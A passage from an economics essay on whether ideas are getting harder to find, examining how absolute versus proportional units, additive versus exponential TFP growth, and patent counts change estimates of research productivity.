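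Density grows by 35 percent a year, so width shrinks by 17.5 percent a year, and the number of nanometres that engineers remove each year shrinks at the same rate. Meanwhile, research effort grows by 6.8 percent a year. The nanometres removed per researcher therefore fall by about 24 percent a year, so chip ideas are also getting harder to find in absolute units.

More generally, suppose we measure some power of density, A^p. It grows at p × g_A, so absolute gains per researcher grow at

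p × g_A − g_I

This is positive when p exceeds g_I/g_A, or 1/r. For chips the threshold is 6.8/35, about 0.19.

| What we measure | Power of density | Absolute gain per researcher, change per year | Proportional gain per researcher, change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 1 | +28% | −6.8% |
| Transistors per unit of length | 1/2 | +11% | −6.8% |
| Fifth root of density | 1/5 | About 0 | −6.8% |
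| Feature width (nanometres removed) | −1/2 | −24% | −6.8% |

The last column doesn't change, because raising density to a power multiplies its growth rate by the same number in every year. Two engineers who prefer different measures of the same chip will therefore agree about the trend in proportional research productivity, which seems a better argument for the proportional unit than mathematical convenience. The proportional unit is also the limiting case of the absolute ones. As p approaches zero, the absolute result approaches −6.8 percent too, because counting percentages is the same as counting absolute changes in the logarithm.

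We can also redefine a quantity by taking its exponential instead of raising it to a power. If we measured technology by the exponential of density, that measure's percentage growth would equal the absolute growth of density, and proportional research productivity would rise by 28 percent a year. Hardly anyone would choose that measure for chips, but it can be sensible for test scores.

The result for the whole economy is harder to overturn because the threshold there is 5.15/1.41, so we would need a quantity that rises with nearly the fourth power of TFP. Income per person rises with roughly the 1.5th power of TFP in a standard model where capital earns a third of income, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. If we count dollars of income per person instead of points of TFP, research productivity falls about 7-fold instead of 12-fold.

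### Should anyone have expected constant productivity?

The chip figures support DeLong's objection to using growth rates per researcher as the benchmark, but the figures for the economy don't. This limits how far the objection can weaken the general finding that ideas are getting harder to find.

Scott Alexander responded to the work of Bloom and colleagues in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), on the blog Slate Star Codex. He first asked whether it was fair to compare a percentage increase in transistors with an absolute number of scientists. He thought productivity would look constant if both were measured in absolute numbers or both in percentage changes.

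The first comparison does not give a constant, because transistors rose 3 million-fold and researchers 18-fold, although both series are exponential. The second gives the constant 35/6.8, which is r. Since r stays constant in any steady growth, no matter how hard improvements are becoming, we cannot use it to tell whether they have become harder.

Alexander's main objection is that constant research productivity was never plausible. The United States economy was growing about 2 percent a year in 1930, and the number of researchers has risen about 25-fold since then. If growth had risen in proportion, it would now be 50 percent a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018. By similar arithmetic, medical research would have made everyone immortal from around the time of the baby boom. If ten early psychologists had ten revolutionary insights in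 a generation, today's hundred thousand psychologists should have a hundred thousand in the same time.

Alexander concludes that the null hypothesis should be "constant progress in science in response to exponential increases in inputs". This is persuasive, but "constant progress" means different things in his examples, since economic growth is a percentage, life expectancy is an amount, and insights are a count. Constant percentage growth and constant absolute growth lead to very different results. If chips had kept gaining transistors at the absolute pace of 1971, a chip in 2014 would have held about 16 times as many as in 1971, instead of 3 million times. Alexander's null hypothesis therefore gives no reason to prefer counting percentage improvements over absolute ones, or the reverse.

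Alexander admits that it also does not explain why progress should behave this way, though he favours the view that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. A more exact reason is that setting records at a steady rate requires exponentially more attempts. Alexander's marathon example fits this quite well. The world had two local marathons in 1900 and now has more than 800, but the record has not fallen any faster.

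Bloom and colleagues also called constant productivity their null hypothesis, but they meant that other economists' models assumed it, so they and Alexander disagree less than it first seems. Alexander was mainly arguing against the conference audience, nearly all of whom thought better institutions could fix the decline. His argument against them is strong, because a decline that appears in almost every field and period is poor evidence that something has recently gone wrong with universities.

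Ricón draws a similar conclusion from the chip data. If every way of selecting the firms gives the same decline, perhaps research has always worked like this and the models are wrong. Ricón also asks why problems should get harder faster than tools get better, but doesn't have a good explanation yet. For example, CERN is far more complex than the Curies' laboratory, but its builders had computers and better materials.

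Jason Crawford defends exponential growth as the baseline but rejects the measure of research productivity. In *Exponential growth is the baseline*, published on The Roots of Progress, Crawford argues that anything that reinvests a constant share of itself at a constant return grows exponentially. For example, an economy that invests 10 percent of its resources each year and gets back 1.3 units for each unit invested grows by 3 percent a year. Research investment grows along with the economy in this account, so Crawford thinks it makes little sense to divide a growth rate by an absolute number of researchers. Similarly, start-ups don't divide their percentage revenue growth by their number of employees and worry when the result falls.

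Crawford is right about a start-up whose revenue and staff both double every year. Its r is 1, so each employee adds the same revenue as before, even though percentage growth per employee halves annually. But if a company's staff had grown 30-fold while its revenue grew 2.5-fold, as research effort and TFP have since 1948, its managers would have good reason to worry whether they measured revenue gains in dollars or percentages.

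Crawford accepts that ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues define it, but denies that this explains stagnation. As far as anyone knows, research productivity was already falling when growth was fastest, and rising investment can offset the decline. It cannot do so indefinitely, because investment includes people, and a population that stops growing cannot supply ever more researchers.

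### Replies in defence of percentages

Alexander reports that many people at the conference raised the objection about units with Michael Webb, who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Webb replied that discoveries naturally produce percentage improvements. If a new material makes transistors 5 percent smaller along one dimension, about 5 percent more of them fit on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred or a million before.

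Webb's reply also shows that comparing researchers to a start-up's employees is flawed, because a salesperson can serve only so many customers, while manufacturers can apply a better material to every transistor at once. But the reply does not establish that an average discovery in 2014 was worth the same percentage improvement as one in 1971. The chip data are consistent with researchers having made many more discoveries, each worth less.

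Bloom and colleagues also defend the unit because they chose it to test models with constant research productivity. If those models were right, 18 times as many researchers should have made chip density grow 18 times as fast, doubling it about every 40 days. The 165,000-fold rise in absolute gains per researcher does not make the models consistent with the slower growth that actually occurred.

They add that exponential growth in living standards matters economically. DeLong partly agrees, noting that innovations do less for people's well-being as people get richer.

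In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, published on What's New Under the Sun, the economist Matt Clancy instead argues that people care about the rate of progress because they are used to it. But habit supports whichever unit a field happens to have grown steadily in, and one of Clancy's examples, that we expect healthcare to save a few more years of life, is an absolute amount.

Clancy's other reply is better, because it starts from absolute gains. If a cook invents one recipe a year, the stock of recipes grows by a smaller percentage each year, although inventing is no harder than before. Clancy responds that many growth models assume almost exactly this, except that they hold constant the number of recipes produced by a given amount of real research *resources*, including equipment, rather than by a given number of cooks.

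Bloom and colleagues set out the algebra. Let R be research spending in real goods, and suppose each unit of it buys the same absolute improvement:

dA/dt = αR

If each unit of research resources, R, adds a constant absolute amount to productivity, A, then the yearly gain in A is proportional to R. When society spends a constant share of its output on research, R grows in step with output, and with a constant population, output grows in step with A. The yearly gain is therefore proportional to A, so A grows at a constant percentage rate.

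In a review of the evidence for the OECD, Clancy imagines that scientists' salaries rise from $20,000 to $80,000 after inflation, while an industry's research budget rises from $20 million to $80 million. The budget is enough to hire 1,000 scientists both before and after the rise, so the number of effective researchers does not change. If every $20,000 of research buys one recipe, the industry invents 1,000 recipes a year at first and 4,000 later. If the stock of recipes has meanwhile grown from 50,000 to 200,000, its annual growth rate is 2 percent in both cases.

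For the whole economy, research productivity still falls when gains are counted in absolute amounts, which makes the objection about units much weaker. The size of the fall depends on whether those gains are divided by the number of researchers or by real research spending. Dividing by researchers gives a 12-fold fall since 1948. If wages rise in step with technology, as they do in the model, dividing by real spending gives a 30-fold fall, the same as in proportional units.

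The argument works less well for a single technology, because chip researchers' wages don't rise in proportion to transistor counts. Even if real wages had tripled between 1971 and 2014, each real dollar of chip research would still have bought about 55,000 times as many additional transistors in 2014 as in 1971.

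## Does productivity grow by constant percentages or by constant amounts?

The 12-fold fall in absolute research productivity since 1948 assumes that TFP grew at a steady percentage rate. Thomas Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, rejected that assumption. He argued that TFP rises by about the same amount every year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The two models are

exponential: A(t + τ) = A(t) × e^(gτ)

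additive: A(t + τ) = A(t) + bτ

where τ is the number of years ahead. In the exponential model, the next gain is proportional to the current level of TFP. In the additive model, it is b whatever the level.

### The forecasting test

Both models fit American data for 1947 to 1983 about equally well, so Philippon used each to predict TFP from 1984 to 2019. The additive forecast stayed close to actual TFP, while the exponential forecast rose far above it. Jenner and Wheeler (2023) repeated the exercise in *Trends in productivity*, a paper from the New South Wales Treasury in Australia. By 2018–19, the exponential forecast was 27 percent too high and the additive one was within 2 percent. They also tried an exponential model whose growth rate drops once, in the 1960s, and its forecast was 13 percent too low.

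If TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year. That gain was 2.45 percent growth at first, but only 1.2 percent once TFP had doubled, after about 40 years. On this account, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s occurred because TFP kept rising by the same amount, which was a shrinking percentage of its level.

A single forecast could succeed by luck, so Philippon (2023) made a new forecast in every year, estimating the trend only from data up to that year and giving recent years more weight. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error as a percentage of average TFP.

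| Data | Years ahead | Additive model | Exponential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1947–2019 | 10 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| United States, 1947–2019 | 20 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| United States, 1890–2019 | 10 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| United States, 1890–2019 | 20 | 14.5 | 20.9 |
| Average of 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 | 10.2 | 16.2 |

At growth rates near 1 percent, it takes a long record to tell a line from an exponential. Over 30 years of 1 percent growth, the two curves, drawn with the same endpoints, never differ by much more than 1 percent, which is less than the usual random variation in a single year's growth. Over the 72 years of the postwar American record, with average growth of 1.36 percent, the gap at the midpoint is about 12 percent, while random variation would typically shift the midpoint by about 5 percent.

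So the postwar data can separate the models, though not by a huge margin. Philippon's simulations support this. He generated 5,000 artificial histories in which TFP grew exponentially, with the same average and variability as the American data. The additive model outperformed the exponential one by the margin seen in the real data, about 1.5 points at ten years, in only 2 percent of these histories, and in 4 percent of those in which growth happened to slow down.

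### Weighing the two models

*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the 2022 paper for not reporting how much more probable the data were under one model than under the other. Philippon's revision added a Bayesian comparison, which starts with a probability for each model and raises the probability of whichever model better predicted what happened. For the United States, the additive model ended with a probability of about one regardless of its starting probability, except when the forecasts covered only one year ahead.

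In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon compared the two models more cautiously, using American data from 1890 to 2022. (Callum Jones is not the Charles Jones of the Jones law of motion.) They gave the additive model a starting probability of only 0.1 and updated it slowly, because noisy data can easily make one model look 20 times as likely as the other. The probability stayed near 0.1 until the 1970s and then rose to almost 1. With TFP set to 1 in 1890, the typical ten-year error was 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential model.

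Jones and colleagues test only two shapes, growth by constant percentages and growth by constant amounts. They admit that they could not reject a curve that bends upward less than an exponential does, so evidence against constant percentages is not equally strong evidence for using constant amounts as the unit.

The claim is narrower in the July 2026 version of the paper. In the February draft, Jones and colleagues described TFP growth as additive "across countries and time periods". In July, they wrote that American TFP growth is "conditionally additive" and that the international data are consistent with this. The phrase seems to mean that a forecaster, given the data so far, should expect the next gain not to scale with the level of TFP. The size of the gains could still shift occasionally.

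They also examined professional forecasts, assuming that people paid to be accurate will abandon a bad model even if theorists keep it. They took ten-year forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and forecasts over shorter and longer horizons from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, and converted them from output per hour to TFP. The survey forecasts fit the additive model much better. The White House forecasts did too, until some optimistic ones from 2017 to 2021. Between 2010 and 2020, the additive model predicted TFP better than the professionals did.

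I give the forecasts less weight than the TFP data. Ten years of growth at 1 percent adds 10 percent if growth is linear and 10.5 percent if it is exponential, and no survey can detect that difference. The forecasts mostly show that professionals expected less growth than past percentage rates implied. Someone who believes in exponential growth but keeps lowering the rate would make similar forecasts. Philippon replies that such a person is merely imitating the additive model.

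### Other countries

The additive model gave smaller ten-year errors in 22 of the 23 countries that Jones and colleagues studied. (Their table shows Greece as the exception, although their text names Ireland.) In New Zealand its error was about a quarter of the exponential model's, and in Japan it was about four fifths. TFP in Taiwan rose roughly fivefold between 1955 and 2017, which should make the two models easy to tell apart, and it grew in close to a straight line. Korea's TFP also grew in close to a straight line. China's record is ambiguous, because TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then grew rapidly.

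Much of this evidence probably isn't independent confirmation, because countries that catch up by adopting foreign technology tend to slow down as they run out of things to copy. An exponential forecast for such a country will then be too high, however productivity grows at the technological frontier.

The gains were not always constant either. Philippon measured them in units of American TFP in 1947. The yearly gain fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards in the euro area, and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan. In the United States it rose slightly, from 0.023 to 0.027. The additive model does better in Europe and Japan because it overestimates productivity by less than the constant-percentage model does. Philippon thinks the slowdown there is real and larger than the end of catch-up growth would explain.

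### Three breaks

No single straight line fits TFP over the past four centuries. To go back before 1890, Philippon used British income per person as a rough guide to TFP, and he treated Britain as the technological leader until 1930 and the United States as the leader after that. To fit the whole period, he needed three breaks at which the yearly gain jumps. In the table, TFP is 1 in 1930.

| Period | Yearly gain | Growth rate at the start | Average growth rate over the period |
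|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.94% | 0.7% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 4.4% | 1.7% |

*Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, an opinion column in the New York Times, noted that such breaks alarm economists, since anyone can add them until a model fits. Philippon replied that each could plausibly have been caused by a widely used new technology, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine for the break around 1930. The break around 1650 is harder to explain because it comes before the Industrial Revolution. Philippon suggested that people may have started working more, which would raise income per person without any new technology.

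For the period since 1890, Jones and colleagues answered the objection by allowing breaks in the exponential model too. The additive model still did better when both models had two breaks, and when it had one break and the exponential model had two.

Over the longer period, the objection has more force. Jenner and Wheeler point out that a chain of straight lines, each steeper than the last, resembles an exponential from a distance. Here the average growth rate even rises from one period to the next. Philippon accepts that the additive equation holds within each technological era but not across eras. He sketches a model in which each year has a small chance of starting a new era, which resets the yearly gain in proportion to the current level of TFP. If a new era starts once a century on average, and growth restarts at 1.9 percent, the average of the three starting rates in the table, expected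 TFP eventually grows exponentially at about 1 percent a year. This exponential growth comes from the proportional resets, since the yearly gain is constant within each era.

### Additive in what?

The economist Tyler Cowen raised two other doubts in *Additive Growth* (2022), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. The additive model fits TFP better than GDP, and TFP may be a "meaning-poor residual". If more innovation now arrives inside new machines, statisticians may count it as investment, and measured TFP growth will slow even though innovation has not.

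*Growth*, a textbook chapter by Boppart and Klenow, describes how GDP per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.5 percent or so a year for two centuries. Philippon can explain part of the difference between this steady percentage growth and his straight-line growth in TFP. When TFP rises in a straight line, firms also add capital, so output per hour curves upward. His model predicted that curve well from 1984 to 2019. But the curve is still flatter than an exponential, and the model needs the breaks in the TFP trend to match two centuries of steady growth.

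The result also depends on how statisticians calculate the residual. Philippon found that in a well-known American series that credits part of growth to better-educated workers, productivity rises by smaller amounts over time. When he removes that adjustment, it rises by constant amounts.

Whether growth is additive also depends on how technology is measured, just as the absolute trend in computer chips depended on whether engineers measured density or width. Some growth models measure technology by how much it multiplies labour instead of output as a whole. With the capital share in Philippon's data, this labour index is TFP raised to the power 1.43. If TFP goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3, the labour index gains 1.7 and then 2.1, so growth that is additive in one index is not additive in the other. Percentages avoid this problem because an index that grows by a constant percentage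 still does so when raised to a power, though the percentage changes.

### Research productivity falls further

Even if the additive model is right about the United States since the war, ideas have become harder to find. Under that model, the economy gains the same amount of TFP each year, but research effort rose 30-fold between 1948 and 2014, so the yearly gain per researcher fell 30-fold.

| United States, 1948–2014 | If TFP grew by a constant percentage | If TFP grew by a constant amount |
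|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in TFP | Rises 2.5-fold | Constant |
| Growth rate of TFP | Constant | Falls from 2.4% to 0.9% |
| Research productivity, absolute unit | Falls 12-fold | Falls 30-fold |
| Research productivity, proportional unit | Falls 30-fold | Falls nearly 80-fold |

Additive growth makes the decline in research productivity steeper in both units, because more of the total gain comes in the early years, when there were few researchers. Philippon says his model does not solve the puzzle of this decline.

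He infers from it that the stock of existing technology neither helps nor hinders new discoveries, which corresponds to a β of 1 in the Jones law of motion. But with research effort growing by 5.15 percent a year and λ at 1, constant gains require a β of about 3 in 1948 and more than 6 by 2014. Jones and colleagues object that formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative activity. They are surely right, but β would be 1 only if total innovative effort had stayed flat while the American population more than doubled.

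David Weil, an economist at Brown University, said in the New York Times column that technological progress depends on how hard the science is and how much research people do, so there is no reason for the yearly gain to be fixed. He also thought that one invention gives the next inventor a better laboratory. Philippon answered that advances seldom build on one another in that way, and gave robots that build better robots as the exception.

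The additive model can, however, describe an economy in which effort grows exponentially. Jenner and Wheeler suggest that ideas may be getting harder to find just fast enough to cancel the growth in effort, as happens when researchers draw ideas from a distribution with a thin, exponential tail. They also discuss a proposal that TFP rises with the logarithm of the number of ideas, so that if the stock of ideas grows from 10 to 40, TFP rises by only about 60 percent. Researchers could keep finding ideas as easily as before, but each idea would add less to TFP than the last, and the gain per researcher would fall as far as if ideas had become harder to find.

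The additive model does change the forecast of growth. Philippon puts American TFP at about 3 in 2020, with a gain of 0.027 a year. Its growth rate would then fall from 0.9 percent in 2020 to below 0.7 percent in 2060. With a constant population, GDP in 2060 would be about 1.6 times its 2020 level, whereas steady TFP growth of 1.2 percent would double it. For New South Wales, Jenner and Wheeler calculate that additive growth would leave the economy about 7 percent smaller in 2041 than the state's official projection, which assumes a constant rate. These forecasts assume no new break in the trend before then. Philippon compared the earlier breaks to a driver shifting gears, and told the Times columnist that the open question is whether AI will be the "fifth gear".

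## Do patent counts or productivity growth measure ideas better?

Whether TFP follows a curve or a straight line, it measures ideas only through their effect on the economy. Patents seem more direct, since each one describes a particular invention and carries a date and an owner. But a patent count is a number of inventions per year, and TFP growth is a percentage. If inventions were the only thing that moved productivity, one equation would connect the two:

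TFP growth = patents per year × average percentage gain per patent

Suppose a country grants 50,000 patents in a year and its TFP rises by 1 percent, so the average patent adds 0.00002 percent to TFP. Later it grants 100,000 patents a year, and TFP still rises by 1 percent. The number of ideas per year has doubled if each patent counts as one idea, but it is unchanged if ideas are counted by TFP growth. Neither count is wrong, because the average patent now adds half as much. The two measures show the same trend only if the average patent raises TFP by a constant percentage, as in Kortum's search theory.

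In *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, the text of a 1994 address, Griliches (1998) complained that some economists studied how research and development (R&D) affects productivity and others studied how it affects patents, but nobody had studied the units in which patents affect productivity, or whether those units had stayed constant. Unless they had, Griliches wrote, "no clear interpretation is possible".

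### Why patents per research dollar fell

Griliches found that domestic patent applications per dollar of company-financed R&D in the United States fell for more than sixty years, starting in the early 1920s, both when productivity growth was speeding up and when it was slowing down. Between 1965 and 1985, applications fell by 0.6 percent a year while R&D spending rose by 4.8 percent a year after inflation, which cut applications per dollar by about two thirds.

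Patent grants also fell in the 1970s, around the time productivity growth slowed, but applications stayed roughly flat. Griliches (1989), in *Patents*, traced the fall in grants to budget trouble and inefficiency at the Patent Office rather than to inventors running out of opportunities.

Griliches offered another explanation for the longer decline in patents per dollar, based on how firms set their research budgets. A firm should keep spending on research until the last dollar brings in only a dollar's worth of invention. Suppose that 1 percent more research yields half a percent more inventions, and that an invention earns $2 million. The firm will then stop when its average spending reaches $1 million per invention. If its market doubles and an invention earns $4 million, it will stop at $2 million per invention, and its patents per dollar will halve.

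The number of patents per research dollar doesn't depend on how plentiful inventions are. When there is more to discover, firms find more but also spend more, so the ratio stays the same. A growing economy would therefore lower the ratio even if ideas were as easy to find as ever.

Griliches also suspected that firms may have relabelled informal tinkering as R&D for tax reasons. He thought corporate laboratories may have crowded out individual inventors too, whose patents tended to be worth less. If so, the average patent became more valuable and the count understated progress. The evidence on this conflicted. The number of claims in a patent, which are the separate things its owner wants to protect, rose by about 2.5 percent a year between 1970 and 1990. But a study of citations found that the average patent had not grown in importance over about the same period.

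### After patenting surged

Domestic patent applications rose sharply in the late 1980s. Griliches remarked that anyone who took patent figures seriously should expect good news about technological change. That expectation turned out to be a useful test of the patent count.

*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) reports that US patent applications grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1968 to 2019, or about fivefold overall. But average productivity growth was no higher after 1984 than before, apart from a temporary rise around 2000, according to *Beyond Patents* in Issues in Science and Technology. If nothing else was holding productivity back, the percentage that the average application added to productivity must have fallen by about four fifths.

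The law probably explains part of this. The United States had created a special court for patents, which strengthened patent owners' legal position and made patents more valuable. Erdil and colleagues warn that such changes can alter patent counts even when research stays the same. Growiec and colleagues describe the gap between patents and productivity as a rising propensity to patent. They suggest that the average patent may have become worse, or that firms may hold a growing pool of good ideas they have yet to turn into products.

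Patent counts, like TFP, require a choice between absolute and proportional units. In the data of Growiec and colleagues, new applications per researcher rose by 1.1 percent a year, or about 1.7-fold in all. Dividing the same applications by the stock of patents in force gives a percentage growth rate, and that rate per researcher fell by 1.3 percent a year, roughly halving in all.

### Counting only the patents that mattered

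Most patents are worth little and a few are worth a great deal, so economists often weight them by their influence on later inventions. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, did this with unusually complete data. They linked American patents from 1977 onwards to Census Bureau records of private firms, and they left out patents with no owner in the United States, because American research spending did not produce those. They then counted three things:

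- patents granted;
- citations that a patent received from other firms' patents within five years;
- "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and which score in the top 5 percent of all patents since 1836 on this measure.

Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by 2012–2016. Citations per dollar rose and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per dollar rose steeply during the boom in personal computers and the internet, then fell back, but ended higher than they began.

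The result depends on which firms are counted. Among companies listed on the stock market, which earlier work had mostly studied, patents per dollar ended below their starting level. Those companies' share of patents also shrank, from 63 to 55 percent. Adjusting for consumer prices, on the other hand, works against the finding, because researchers' wages, which Bloom and colleagues used to adjust research spending, rose faster. If wages grew by about 0.85 percent a year, as Growiec and colleagues report, patents per effective researcher would have roughly doubled.

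Weighting patents only partly solves the problem of a changing unit. When patenting booms, more later patents could cite each earlier one, so citations can rise without any improvement in quality. The text measure avoids some of this by adjusting for the year, but it still favours early patents in fields that later become crowded. Weighting also cannot account for inventions that firms kept as trade secrets. Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and be getting harder to find.

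They also asked how strongly a firm's patents respond to its own research. In the late 1970s, 10 percent more R&D went with about 2.5 percent more patents, and by the 2010s with nearly 5 percent more. This response resembles λ in the Jones law of motion, measured within a single firm. It does not measure β, because a firm's patents could respond more strongly to extra R&D even as ideas become harder for all firms to find.

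A shrinking pool should instead show up as fewer patents per firm after accounting for research inputs. Fort and colleagues estimated this in 18 ways, using different inputs and different kinds of patent, and found a significant long-run decline in only two. But one of the two used the most ordinary measures, patents granted and R&D spending.

### The argument in *Asterisk*

In 2025 the magazine Asterisk used an earlier version of this study to argue that ideas are not getting harder to find. It counted patents as ideas because a patented technology must be new enough to qualify for protection and valuable enough to be worth patenting. It reported that patents per research dollar had risen by 50 percent since 1977, though with enough variation that the rise was uncertain, and that breakthroughs per dollar had tripled. In the 2026 version, breakthroughs rise and then fall, a less simple pattern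 than that tripling suggests.

The article makes a good objection to Bloom and colleagues, which is that measures like theirs count only the ideas that people use. If plant breeders develop a better seed every year but farmers don't buy it, crop yields will stall, and anyone who measures ideas by yields will conclude that the breeders have become less productive.

*Asterisk* went on to blame markets, partly because the earlier version had found that the average patent had become less valuable. That version estimated a patent's value from how far a firm's share price moves when it receives the patent. But in Griliches's budgeting example, firms stop spending sooner on an invention that earns less, so patents per dollar go up. The 50 percent rise might then reflect the falling value of patents, and would be weak evidence of how hard ideas are to find.

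### From patents to sales

Fort and colleagues offer evidence against the claim that patents have become worse. If patents had become worse, firms that add them should now grow less than such firms used to. The researchers compared the growth of each firm's sales per worker over five years with the growth of its stock of patents, allowing for the firm's size and age and for shocks common to all firms. They found that the link had become stronger. In 1977–1982, a firm whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points.

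This comes close to the link that Griliches wanted, but it relates percentage changes to percentage changes. A firm that goes from 10 patents to 11 and a firm that goes from 1,000 to 1,100 have both enlarged their stock by 10 percent, so the estimate implies the same extra growth for both, although the first added one patent and the second added a hundred. The link can therefore hold steady, or even strengthen somewhat, while each patent adds a smaller and smaller percentage.

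Across all patenting firms, the contribution of patents to sales growth also failed to keep pace with real R&D spending. Patents accounted for between 1 and 4 percentage points of sales growth in every five-year period, while real R&D spending rose 2.9-fold. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents per year need not mean faster growth in the stock of patents, and they suggest that weaker spillovers between firms may also have slowed growth. Their evidence is consistent with inventions being as easy to patent as ever while percentage growth has become harder to achieve.

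### What else moves productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) can capture any idea that raises measured output, patented or not, but it also captures much that has nothing to do with ideas.

Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year, capital by 4 percent and the number of workers by 1 percent. If capital earns a third of income, capital and labour together account for 2 percentage points of growth, and TFP grows by 1 percent. If capital earns 40 percent, TFP grows by 0.8 percent. If capital earns a third but better schooling makes workers half a percent more productive each year, TFP grows by 0.67 percent. Research is the same in all three cases. Erdil and colleagues note that economists usually estimate labour's share by dividing wages by GDP and assign the rest to capital. This method can mislead when firms have market power or when land and natural resources matter.

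TFP also rises when resources move to firms that use them better, which requires no new technology. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the movement of sales towards firms with high markups produced about half of American TFP growth between 1997 and 2015. TFP sometimes falls, which taken literally would mean a negative number of ideas. It has stagnated for decades in Italy and Canada, although engineers there have presumably not lost technical knowledge.

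Errors in measuring prices also distort productivity growth, because statisticians use prices to separate real output from inflation. Until 1986, the American national accounts treated computer prices as unchanging. The index that replaced this assumption fell by about 15 percent a year, and it alone accounted for about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity during the 1980s. Griliches found a similar problem with drug prices. A generic drug typically arrives at half the price of the original, but the price index treated it as a separate product and did not fall. When patients switched to the generic, the industry's measured output went down.

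These errors can change conclusions about research. Griliches estimated a 36 percent return to R&D across 143 manufacturing industries from 1973 to 1989. Leaving out just the computer industry reduced the estimate to 13 percent. For 1978 to 1989, correcting the figures for electronic components and drugs raised the estimate without computers from about 12 percent to 35 percent. The sectors whose output statisticians could measure reasonably well shrank from about half of the American economy in 1947 to less than a third in 1990.

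Still, TFP seems the safer guide to the long-run trend, because the trend is much larger than the likely errors. If measurement error explained the whole 30-fold fall in proportional research productivity since 1948, true TFP growth would now be above 40 percent a year. Patents per research dollar have risen only 1.5-fold, and that rise disappears if the average patent has lost a third of its value since the 1970s, which is easy to believe. Patent counts are more useful for comparing similar firms at the same time, because the firms all face the same law.

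### What each measure implies about the returns to research

Patents and TFP give very different values of β, which measures how fast percentage improvements become harder to find. Michael Porter and Scott Stern compared patents with the number of full-time researchers in 2000, and a large literature has estimated how the existing stock of ideas affects new discoveries. Neves and Sequeira (2018) combined these estimates in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* and, according to Erdil and colleagues, found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas. If a larger stock still helps researchers, but less than proportionally, β lies between 0 and 1.

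We get a similar answer from Growiec and colleagues' figures if we treat the stock of patents in force as the level of technology. The patent rows in the table use Bloom and colleagues' method for calculating β, with λ set to 1.

| Measure of technology | Measure of research | β | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents in force | Number of researchers | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Patents in force | Effective researchers | 0.7 | 1.5 |
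| United States TFP | Effective researchers | Above 3 | About 0.3 |

The estimates in the patent rows are rough. The patent stock leaves out every idea whose patent has expired, and simply dividing the growth rate of the stock by the growth rate of research gives returns of only about 1.

Growiec and colleagues prefer a different model, in which research needs equipment as well as people. They estimate that extra researchers are a poor substitute for missing equipment. The stock of research capital grew by 3.4 percent a year, almost exactly as fast as patent applications. Once they include it, the remaining productivity of research fluctuates around a constant level. They conclude that ideas require more sophisticated laboratories, not that they are inherently harder to find, although an idea that needs a more expensive laboratory is harder to find in an ordinary sense.

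Much of the gap between the patent rows and the TFP row may come from the difference in units. Doubling the stock of patents does not double productivity. Fort and colleagues estimate that 10 percent more patents go with between 1.2 and 3.7 percent more sales per worker. If research has returns between 1 and 1.9 in patents, its returns in productivity would be between about 0.1 and 0.7, a range that includes the TFP estimate of 0.3. This conversion is crude, since it uses estimates from individual firms and ignores what they learn from one another. But it shows that a return above 1 in patents and a return of 0.3 in TFP can describe the same research.

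## How does the choice of output unit change the estimated returns to research?

Patents and TFP measure different things, so converting a return in patents into a return in productivity requires an estimate of how the two are related. But often two measures describe the same technology and one is a power of the other, so the conversion is exact. For example, the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip is the square of the number that fit along a millimetre.

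### Raising the measure to a power

Start with the Jones law of motion for a technology A:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Suppose someone prefers to report B = A^k, where k is a fixed positive number. The logarithm of B is k times the logarithm of A, so B grows k times as fast:

(1/B)(dB/dt) = k × (1/A)(dA/dt) = kθ A^(−β) I^λ

Since A = B^(1/k), we can replace A^(−β) with B^(−β/k):

(1/B)(dB/dt) = kθ B^(−β/k) I^λ

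This is the Jones law again, with a new constant in front. The exponent on research effort is still λ, but β has become β/k. The returns to research are therefore

λ ÷ (β/k) = k × λ/β = k × r

If k is 2, B doubles twice each time A doubles. The same slowdown is spread over two doublings instead of one, so β is half as large and r is twice as large. For chips, r is about 5 if we count transistors per unit of area, and about 2.6 per unit of length.

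The growth rates here have to be continuous (logarithmic). If A triples in a year, A² rises ninefold, and the logarithm of A² rises exactly twice as much as the logarithm of A. In ordinary percentages, A grows by 200 percent and A² by 800 percent, which is four times as much.

People who measure output by different powers of the same unit will agree on whether percentage improvements are getting harder to find, but not on how much harder they get with each doubling of output. This makes technologies hard to compare. Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 0.2 for chip density and as much as 7.2 for corn yields. Most of that gap must be real, since closing it by changing the unit would mean measuring corn by the 36th power of its yield. But chip buyers care about usefulness, and if that rises with the square root of density, the β that matters to them is 0.4.

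### Total factor productivity in two units

Economists write the technology of a whole economy in two common ways:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y = K^α × (Z × L)^(1−α)

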